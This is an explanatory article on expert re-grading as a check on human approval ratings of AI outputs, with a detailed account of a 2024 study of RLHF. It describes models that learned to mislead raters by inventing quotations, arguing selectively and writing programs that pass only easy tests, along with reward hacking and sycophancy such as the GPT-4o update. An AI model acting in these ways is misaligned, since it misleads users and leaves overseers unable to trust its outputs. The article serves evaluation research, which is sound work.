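# Expert re-grading as a check on human approval ratings of AI outputs

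## What expert re-grading is, and why approval ratings need a check

Expert re-grading checks whether human approval of an AI system's outputs tracks their correctness. Ordinary raters judge a set of outputs, usually quickly. Better-placed graders, such as specialists in the subject or people without a time limit, then judge the same outputs, and whoever runs the check compares the two sets of verdicts. The comparison matters because developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on what human raters approve. If raters approve wrong answers, training can make a model produce more of them while its approval ratings rise.

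Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results. Search Engine Journal reported that the Guardian had sent a number of these summaries on health questions to charities and medical experts. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A hypothetical rater with a minute to spare and no medical training would probably approve it, since eating less fat is familiar health advice and the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous. Patients often lose weight because they digest and absorb food badly, so they need calories, and fat is a dense source of them. In its leaflet *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), the hospice Dorothy House answers no to the question of whether to follow a low-fat diet. In *What diet should I eat with pancreatic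 cancer?*, Pancreatic Cancer UK advises patients who have lost weight to cook with high-fat foods and to take more of their replacement enzymes with fattier meals. Google disputed the Guardian's reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual.

### How ratings become a training signal

Raters' judgments reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a process that starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Human raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The developer uses these records to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. The language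 model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step usually includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from where it started.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

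$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers and $r$ is the reward model's score. When the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. When one answer leads by one point, it predicts that raters will choose that answer about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer about one point higher.

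A preference is also weaker evidence of quality than an approval. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them can be wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference label "is not a direct measurement of output quality". A re-grading study therefore normally asks raters to judge one output at a time as correct or good.

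RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check, and many teams replace some human ratings with ratings from other AI models. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, so the raters' mistakes still affect the result. Re-grading is most useful where no automatic check exists, such as in health advice.

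### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate notation for three quantities.

- **True correctness**, $R^*$, is whether the output is in fact right. Studies typically establish it with several expert evaluators who have no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- **Human approval**, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what an individual rater says, typically under time pressure. Raters overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
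- **The reward model's score**, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number that training actually raises. It inherits the raters' weaknesses and adds errors of its own.

Expert re-grading is an attempt to estimate $R^*$ on a sample small enough to afford. A gold label is the verdict that researchers treat as true in a study, but it can also be wrong.

Suppose first that training exploits only the reward model, so $R^{\text{train}}$ rises and $R^{\text{human}}$ does not. The resulting flaws are often obvious. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model. People who read such output reject it, which is why Wen and colleagues consider this failure the less harmful one. Researchers can also detect it statistically, without an expert. Lambert describes an experiment by Anthropic, the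 developer of the Claude models, in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

Neither alarm works well when wrong answers persuade people. The output reads well, so a developer who spot-checks it may approve it as the raters did. A second reward model learned from the same kind of rater and probably makes the same mistakes, so both scores can rise together. Adding more raters doesn't fix this. Averaging cancels random errors, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that it doesn't remove a shift in one common direction, and they argue that checks on whether raters agree can miss the shift too. They are concerned with shifts caused by stress, which they propose as a hypothesis without data,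 but the arithmetic is the same for any cause. If a hundred raters all believe that fat is bad for cancer patients, they will agree with one another, so an agreement check won't flag the error.

However, training against a reward model gives the language model direct feedback from $R^{\text{train}}$ and none from $R^{\text{human}}$, so a trick that fools the reward model raises human approval only if it also works on real people. Wen and colleagues consider this harder to achieve through training. Persuading people should then be rarer than fooling the reward model, as well as harder to notice. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Lambert also lists long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful among the symptoms of over-training, and many readers would approve those answers.

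### Ordinary rater error and approval gaming

Raters make mistakes even when the model wasn't trained to please them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI medical answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as doctors' answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of the ten domain experts interviewed worried about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead a non-expert. Neither study compares a model before and after training, so neither can show that training made anything worse.

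Approval gaming is a rise in approval caused by training that makes wrong outputs more convincing. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this. In an invented example, raters judge 100 answers from a model before RLHF. Fifty are wrong, and the raters approve 20 of those. They then judge 100 answers to the same questions after RLHF. Fifty are wrong again, but now the raters approve 30 of them. The original 20 are ordinary rater error, and the extra 10 are candidates for approval gaming. An expert who re-grades only the second batch finds 30 wrongly approved answers but cannot separate the 10 from the 20.

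How could one turn into the other? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

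The first factor on the right is the model's behavior before training, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. Agreement rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$ and about 65% at $\beta = 2$. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 8% at $\beta = 1$. So a modest but consistent preference among raters can greatly change the model's behavior, in whichever direction the reward favors. But if the model never agrees with the false belief before training, agreement stays at zero whatever the reward.

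Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement went up on those prompts and down on the rest. This is decent evidence for the link from reward to behavior, but it isn't evidence of approval gaming as such, because the experiment measured reward scores and agreement, not human approval.

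Evidence on the whole chain is thin. The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a clear increase, but empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims all became more common on a marketplace benchmark. These experiments measured misleading language, which is not the same as wrong answers. The main before-and-after study of correctness with human raters is by Wen and colleagues. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute its evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, but they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

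In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations and a small user trial, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

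In this episode, training changed the model, and the testers, who were better placed to judge it, noticed something that approval ratings had missed. But they reported their impressions of the model's manner, whereas expert re-graders would have re-judged the same answers for correctness. The testers' doubts were also not quantified, which may be part of why they were outweighed by figures that were. Chandna and colleagues regard training on user feedback as importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgments, so the episode doesn't settle what happens in ordinary RLHF.

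### Knowledge, time and information

The word "expert" covers at least three advantages that a re-grader can have over the first rater. A dietitian who rejects the low-fat advice has more knowledge. A careful reader who spends an hour on a long document, when the first rater had three minutes, has more time but may know no more about the subject. Other graders have more information, such as the source document, a reference solution, the results of hidden tests, or a log of what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* deals with raters who lack this last advantage. In one example, a model answers a question and also alters a file, out of the rater's sight, so that the answer appears to be true. More knowledge or time wouldn't help that rater, but anyone who could see the change to the file would catch the deception.

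Studies often don't distinguish clearly between these advantages. Wen and colleagues call their raters, who worked under a time limit, "expert human subjects", and describe true correctness as the verdict of "untimed expert human evaluators", so the difference between the two groups is the time limit. One advantage can also substitute for another. For example, a layperson with half an hour and the hospice leaflet would probably reject the low-fat advice as surely as the dietitian did.

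The right remedy depends on why raters miss errors. If they run out of time, the developer can extend the limit. If they can't see the evidence, the developer can show it to them. Only a lack of knowledge calls for hiring specialists, who are expensive. A study that gives its re-graders more time, evidence and knowledge all at once may find a large gap between their grades and the raters' without showing which remedy the developer needs.

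### The logic of the check

To test for approval gaming, an evaluator gives the same prompts to a model before and after RLHF. Ordinary raters judge both sets of outputs under their usual conditions, without knowing which version wrote them. Graders better able to check correctness then judge the same outputs, without knowing the source or the raters' verdicts. If approval and correctness rise together, the raters have detected a real improvement. If approval rises but correctness rises much less or not at all, and the raters approve a larger share of the wrong answers than before, the result fits approval gaming. With outputs from only one version, the evaluator can still measure how often raters approve errors, but can't tell whether training contributed.

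The result depends on the evaluator's choices. One is the time limit, since a short enough one will make any rater look gullible. Another is the panel of experts whose verdicts serve as the gold label, because a mistake the panel shares will look like a mistake by the raters. The wording of the question also matters, because an expert may judge an answer correct but still be unwilling to give it to a patient. When experts disagree, an evaluator who drops the disputed items keeps the easy ones, where raters do best, and so may understate how often raters err. Sampling outputs that look suspicious can overstate it, because they will contain more errors than the model's ordinary work.

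## Deciding what to compare and which rates to compute

The records of a training run are easy to inspect, but they can't show whether the approved answers are right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training in which a fixed automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the check gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training runs the same way and leaves the same records in both, so any alarm based on those records goes off equally often. The argument also applies to raters' approvals, provided that nothing else in the records bears on correctness. An evaluator therefore needs verdicts from outside the training run, and has to choose which outputs to collect them for.

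### Which versions of the model to compare

The "before" version should be the model just before RLHF. Starting from a raw language model, which only continues text, would mix the effect of RLHF with that of any training in between. Both versions should answer the same prompts, preferably ones that neither was trained on, and raters should judge all the outputs in random order. If they judged the "before" set in March and the "after" set in June, a drift in their standards would look like an effect of training. Wen and colleagues also never showed a rater the same question twice, since someone who has already worked through a question may judge a second answer to it more accurately.

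A before-and-after comparison can't show what better training would have achieved. To find that out, the evaluator needs a third model, trained from the same starting point on true correctness. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built such a control in a setting without human raters. Their model explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. Because a computer can work out exactly which features those are, the researchers could train one copy of the model on exact scores and other copies on flawed scores, then measure the true score of each.

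All the copies started at a true score of 0.731, and the control reached 0.871 on average. One flawed reward gave the model credit for naming enough features to settle the decision and didn't penalize it for also naming irrelevant ones. The copy trained on it learned to pad its explanations. Its score under that reward ended at 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. Another copy, rewarded only for stating the right decision, ended at a true score of 0.714. The flawed reward left it about 0.16 below the control, but comparing it only with its starting score would make it look as if training had done almost nothing.

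Wen and colleagues trained a control of this kind and had human raters judge its outputs on 160 questions. Its correctness improved, and its false-approval rate rose much less than that of the models trained on imitations of human judgment. This is some evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing. But a control trained on correctness bypasses the reward model, so it can't show whether the reward model had the information it needed. Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model in the reading task scored answers without seeing the story they were about. An evaluator has to check for this separately, because a model may learn only to sound correct if correct answers earn no extra reward.

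The control's outputs can also be unclear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the starting model. So raters can make more mistakes on the control than on the starting model, even when nothing has persuaded them. It's better to compare false approvals across the three models than overall error rates, which also count right answers that raters rejected because they were confused.

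An evaluator with a larger budget can re-grade outputs from several points in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with AI judges in place of people. One judge supplied the reward by marking answers against a checklist, and three stronger judges marked the same answers every 25 steps. When the training judge was weak, the model's score on an independent medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of that gain. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have seen an improvement and missed the decline. The researchers call their three judges a stronger reference, not ground truth, and it is sensible to regard most panels the same way.

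### The four cells

Once raters and re-graders have both judged an output, it falls into one of four cells: approved and right, approved and wrong, rejected and right, or rejected and wrong. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 outputs from each version. It has two possible "after" columns with the same approval and correctness.

| | Before training | After: wrong outputs more convincing | After: right outputs easier to recognize |
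|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and right | 450 | 460 | 550 |
| Approved and wrong | 150 | 240 | 150 |
| Rejected and right | 160 | 150 | 60 |
| Rejected and wrong | 240 | 150 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Correctness | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Approval-correctness gap | – | 10 points | 10 points |
| Error share among approved outputs | 25% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| False-approval rate | 38.5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |

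Write $a$ for approved and right, $b$ for approved and wrong, $c$ for rejected and right, $d$ for rejected and wrong, and $N$ for the total. Then

$$\text{error share among approved outputs} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{false-approval rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

The approval-correctness gap is the change in the approval rate minus the change in correctness. With $\Delta$ for the change from before training to after, the right answers that raters approved cancel out:

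$$\text{gap} = \Delta\frac{a+b}{N} - \Delta\frac{a+c}{N} = \Delta\frac{b}{N} - \Delta\frac{c}{N}.$$

So the gap grows by the same amount whether raters approve one more wrong output or reject one fewer right one. In the middle column, wrong approvals rose from 15% to 24% of all outputs and wrongful rejections fell from 16% to 15%, which widened the gap by ten points. In the last column, wrong approvals stayed at 15% and wrongful rejections fell from 16% to 6%, which also widened it by ten points.

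The last column shows an improvement. Perhaps the model learned to show its steps, so raters now recognize right answers they used to reject. A developer who looked only at the gap would find this model and the one in the middle column equally suspect, but the false-approval rate stays at 38.5% in the last column and climbs to 61.5% in the middle one.

Reporting the share of right outputs that raters approve also helps. Before training, raters approved 74% of the right outputs and 38.5% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 35 points. In the middle column the figures are 75% and 61.5%, a difference of about 14 points, so approval has become a much weaker sign that an answer is right. If both shares rose by the same amount, the more likely explanation would be a change of style that made every answer more persuasive. That would still count as approval gaming if training caused it.

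### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Someone about to rely on an approved answer needs the error share among approved outputs, which is the chance that such an answer is wrong. The false-approval rate is more useful for studying the raters, because it measures the share of wrong answers that they approve.

The error share depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose raters always approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, a third of the approved ones will be wrong. If 90% are right, only about 5% of the approved ones will be wrong, even though the raters are no better at spotting errors. The medical counterpart of the error share is a test's predictive value. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns against applying a predictive value measured in patients who had surgery to patients at a first assessment,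 because disease is not equally common in the two groups.

Moya and colleagues point out that the error share can fall while the number of wrong approvals grows. Suppose raters went from approving 600 outputs, 150 of them wrong, to approving 900, 198 of them wrong. The error share would drop from 25% to 22%, but users would see 48 more approved errors.

Many papers call the false-approval rate the "false positive rate", but others use that phrase for something else. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software whether they would accept AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. An appendix to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) defines a "false positive rate" as the share of passing changes that maintainers would merge. This is one minus a kind of error share, so it is a different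 quantity from the false-approval rate in other studies. Checking the denominator is safer than relying on the name. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept denominators apart for this reason in its audit of 33 studies of whether code fixes are correct. The "exploitation rate" of Mahmoud and colleagues is also an error share. It covers only the checklist items that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, and gives the proportion that all three stronger judges rejected. On medical questions with the weak judge, this proportion rose from 39% to 65% over training.

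### Why the rejected outputs matter

Having experts re-grade only the outputs that raters approved saves money, but of the rates in the lower half of the table that depend on correctness, it gives only the error share among approved outputs. In the middle column, the experts find 240 wrong outputs among the 700 approved ones. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 rejected outputs could also be wrong, so the false-approval rate could be anywhere from 100% (240 of 240) down to 44% (240 of 540). For the "before" version, the same reasoning gives a range of 27% to 100%. The ranges overlap so much that the evaluator can't tell whether the rate went up.

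Doctors call a milder form of this mistake verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 25 of those are healthy. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 35 of those are healthy. Counting only people who had a biopsy, the scan gives a false alarm for 25 of 60 healthy people, or 42%. Scaling the biopsy results up to the full size of each group lowers the rate to about 9%. A false alarm corresponds to a wrong answer that raters approve. An evaluator who re-grades most of the approved outputs but only a few of the rejected ones, and then pools them, can therefore overstate the false-approval rate several times over.

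The remedy is to re-grade a random sample of the rejected outputs and weight it to stand for all of them. But the sample can't be tiny. If experts re-grade 10 of the 300 rejected outputs and find 5 wrong, the estimated false-approval rate is 61.5%. If they find 4 wrong, it is 66.7%, so one verdict changes the estimate by about five points.

METR mostly avoided reviewing failing changes by assuming that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and a valid change had failed the tests on only one issue. This check is useful and takes few reviews, but making the same assumption about human raters would be risky. In the example above, 160 of the 400 outputs they rejected before training were correct.

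### Comparing questions that both versions got wrong

The false-approval rate can rise because the mix of questions the model gets wrong has changed. Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions, where errors stand out, and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Before training, the model gets 200 easy and 200 hard questions wrong, and raters approve 160 of the 400 wrong answers, or 40%. After training, the model answers 150 of those easy questions correctly, and nothing else changes. It now gets 50 easy and 200 hard questions wrong, and raters approve 130 of the 250 wrong answers, or 52%. The rate has risen by 12 points even though the model has improved and no wrong answer has become more convincing.

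If the evaluator looks only at the 250 questions that both versions got wrong, the rate is 52% both before and after, and the false alarm disappears. This is why Wen and colleagues computed their false-approval rates only on such questions. They also planned for this when sampling, drawing 200 of their 250 questions equally from those both versions got right and those both got wrong.

This comparison discards data, and the questions left over are probably harder than average, so the resulting rate doesn't describe the model's ordinary work. An evaluator should report it next to the rate for all wrong outputs. The comparison also doesn't rule out a different innocent explanation. A program with five bugs and a program with one bug are both wrong, and a rater who approves only the second may be responding to real progress. A finer measure of quality can help test this explanation. In one case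 that Wen and colleagues describe, progress can't explain the rater's approval, because the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier program, which the rater had recognized as wrong, passed 58.3%.

### Where the gold labels come from

Every rate above except the approval rate requires someone or something to decide which outputs are wrong. Experts can do this, but for some tasks they are an unnecessary expense.

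For programs, an evaluator can run tests. Wen and colleagues used a programming benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem, and counted a program as right if it passed all of them. Tests are fast and consistent, but they can be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tougher tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that AI systems try to fix. About one in five fixes that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Weak tests are a particular problem for re-grading because they miss the subtle bugs that raters also miss. The evaluator then counts these faulty programs as both right and approved, so the measured false-approval rate is too low.

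Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tests rejected working code because they required details the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete fixes. Comparing the text of a fix with the original developer's can't replace testing. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 fixes judged correct were written differently from the developer's own. They also distinguish tests that influenced a system's choices from tests held back for the final assessment. Tests used to reward the model during training can't also supply the gold labels.

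Mathematics allows a stronger check, because a program can verify every logical step of a proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how this was done in 2026 for a famously long proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) observes that a person then has to verify only that the short formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. That still takes knowledge, and if the statement is badly written, even a flawless proof of it will wrongly receive a gold label. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that found 398 defects a machine could confirm, including statements with counterexamples and theorems that were true only vacuously.

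When the answer is in a document, careful readers without a time limit may be enough. In the reading benchmark that Wen and colleagues used, three to five such readers determined the right answer to each question. This works because the readers can see the evidence. It would probably fail for the low-fat advice to cancer patients if the readers had no reliable leaflet to consult.

Later events can also settle a question, for example when a forecast comes true or a piece of software crashes. But they are slow to arrive and tend to cover mostly approved answers, because those are the ones people act on. A bad software fix that a reviewer accepted may lead to a bug report, while a good fix that the reviewer rejected never runs. Using a different source for the missing cases creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which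 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot became apparent later. Using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. Re-grading would have the same problem if approved outputs went to specialists and rejected ones went to a cheap automatic check.

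Experts are the remaining option for outputs whose correctness depends on specialized knowledge that no test, proof checker or document can supply, such as medical advice for a particular patient or a judgment that a code change fits the purpose of a project. Their verdicts are fallible too. When METR asked project maintainers to review code changes, it mixed in human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR reported the results for AI systems relative to that figure. Even where a cheaper source of labels exists, it is worth hiring experts to check a small random sample of both approved and rejected outputs. If they often overturn the cheaper labels, the evaluator learns this before using those labels to compute a false-approval rate.

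## A worked case: the 2024 study of reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues released the main study checking human ratings of a model's outputs before and after training in September 2024, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that people approved more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were not correct more often. The raters' results are hard to dismiss, but critics who examined the training code dispute what caused them.

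### The tasks and the training

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues cut the four options per question to two, the right one and the most popular wrong one, so a random guess was right half the time. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, which the model had to solve in Python.

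Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For reading, the researchers trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. They then optimized these "before" versions with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for RLHF, trying three rewards across the two tasks.

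Two of the rewards were for the reading questions. The first, which Wen and colleagues call the task-specific reward, was a reward model trained on 8,525 examples to imitate human verdicts on answers with arguments. Those verdicts came from an earlier study that gave its judges no time limit. The second, the general reward, was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better reply.

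For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that mimicked their raters. In a pilot, raters had mostly judged programs by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The rule therefore rewarded a program if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule is a reasonable imitation of a programmer checking code in a hurry, but the experiment only simulates RLHF because no human feedback entered the training.

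### The raters and the sample

Wen and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 45 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. After each person judged ten trial arguments, the researchers dropped those who were very inaccurate, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after removing those who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's or wrote careless tests. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical annotators, though the programming group was small.

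Reading raters had three minutes per output, with the passage in front of them. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for the relevant part. Programming raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The interface blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

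Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. A rating of 50%, or "unsure", therefore counted as a rejection, so approval could rise just because unsure raters became slightly more confident.

Raters earned $3 for a correct reading verdict and $1.50 otherwise. A programming verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. If a rater thought a verdict had an even chance of being right, full confidence would pay $5 on average, 75% confidence $3, and "unsure" $2. A rater who wanted the most money would therefore always claim full confidence. The researchers had meant to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The approval figures are more reliable,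 because raters still earned more on average by choosing the verdict they thought more likely.

For each comparison, the researchers used 200 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong, and 50 on which only one was right. This mix isn't representative of the model's ordinary work, so they reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and raters' errors over all questions. The false-approval rates didn't need reweighting and are based on the roughly 100 questions per comparison that both versions got wrong.

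### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little | −1.8 points | little |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

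With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, an approval-correctness gap of 11.2 points. The published figures are enough to work out how much of the gap came from wrong approvals and how much from fewer wrongful rejections. Write $A$, $C$ and $E$ for the changes in approval, correctness and the share of wrong verdicts. Every wrong verdict is either a wrong approval or a wrongful rejection, so

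$$\text{change in wrong approvals} = \frac{A + E - C}{2}, \qquad \text{change in wrongful rejections} = \frac{E + C - A}{2}.$$

For the general reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 9.3 percentage points as a share of all outputs, and rejections of correct answers fell by 1.9 points. So most of the gap came from people approving more wrong answers.

If correctness stayed flat, the same sum roughly works for the other two columns. In programming, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrongful rejections by about 5, so these raters got worse in both directions. The approval figure doesn't show this. It rose by only 6 points, the least of the three, although the share of wrong verdicts rose the most.

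The false-approval rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. If each output received one verdict, which fits the 150 hours of evaluation that Wen and colleagues report, a sample of about 100 questions gives each increase a margin of error of about 13 points. All three exceed that margin, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the published one.

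Most raters, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors on the outputs from after RLHF than on those from before. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. A paired test across raters gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming result is borderline, as one would expect with only ten raters.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether raters had tried less hard on the later outputs. Programming raters spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The check is less useful for reading because raters used the full three minutes on both versions, so their times couldn't show a difference in how much work they wanted to do.

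The control model, trained on true correctness, produced different results on the two tasks. In reading, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage good arguments. The model's explanations were mostly unconvincing and left raters unsure. Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, the model's low false-approval rate partly reflects poor writing rather than honesty. In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated, which is stronger evidence that a better reward would have avoided the problem.

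### How wrong outputs persuaded people

Both reading models invented evidence, but the version from before RLHF often invented quotations that were irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about the funding of open-access journals, which are free to read. The RLHF-trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics and the names of researchers. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

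Other arguments used real text selectively. In a science-fiction story, beings called Belphins rule the Earth, and the answer options were that they are robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story in support. The rater noticed that the earlier version's quotation didn't rule out robots, but thought the later version had supplied the evidence needed. This kind of error is hard to catch in three minutes because the rater has to find the part of the story that the argument left out, and checking that a quotation is genuine doesn't help with that.

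The trained model also contradicted itself less. The earlier version sometimes argued for one option and then endorsed the other, which raters spotted easily. After RLHF, the model stuck to its choice and its reasoning looked orderly, even when one step didn't follow from the last. None of these habits is bad in itself, but the earlier contradictions had been a useful sign that the model couldn't work out the answer.

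Programs misled raters in a different way. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a rater tried. Wrong programs from after RLHF could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen those tests in training. Training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two easy tests. Raters also wrote easy tests, so a model that learned to handle easy cases would pass both sets.

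The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. And they contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. In one problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a line. The program written before training looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the rater saw the mistake in the code. The program written after training didn't make that mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

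Wen and colleagues then asked whether a developer could detect wrong programs without relying on human judges. They tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked them correctly about 99% of the time. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, so the developer would still have needed outside verdicts on the programs. Perhaps a model that has merely learned to pass easy tests has no internal sign of misbehavior to find.

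### What counted as correct

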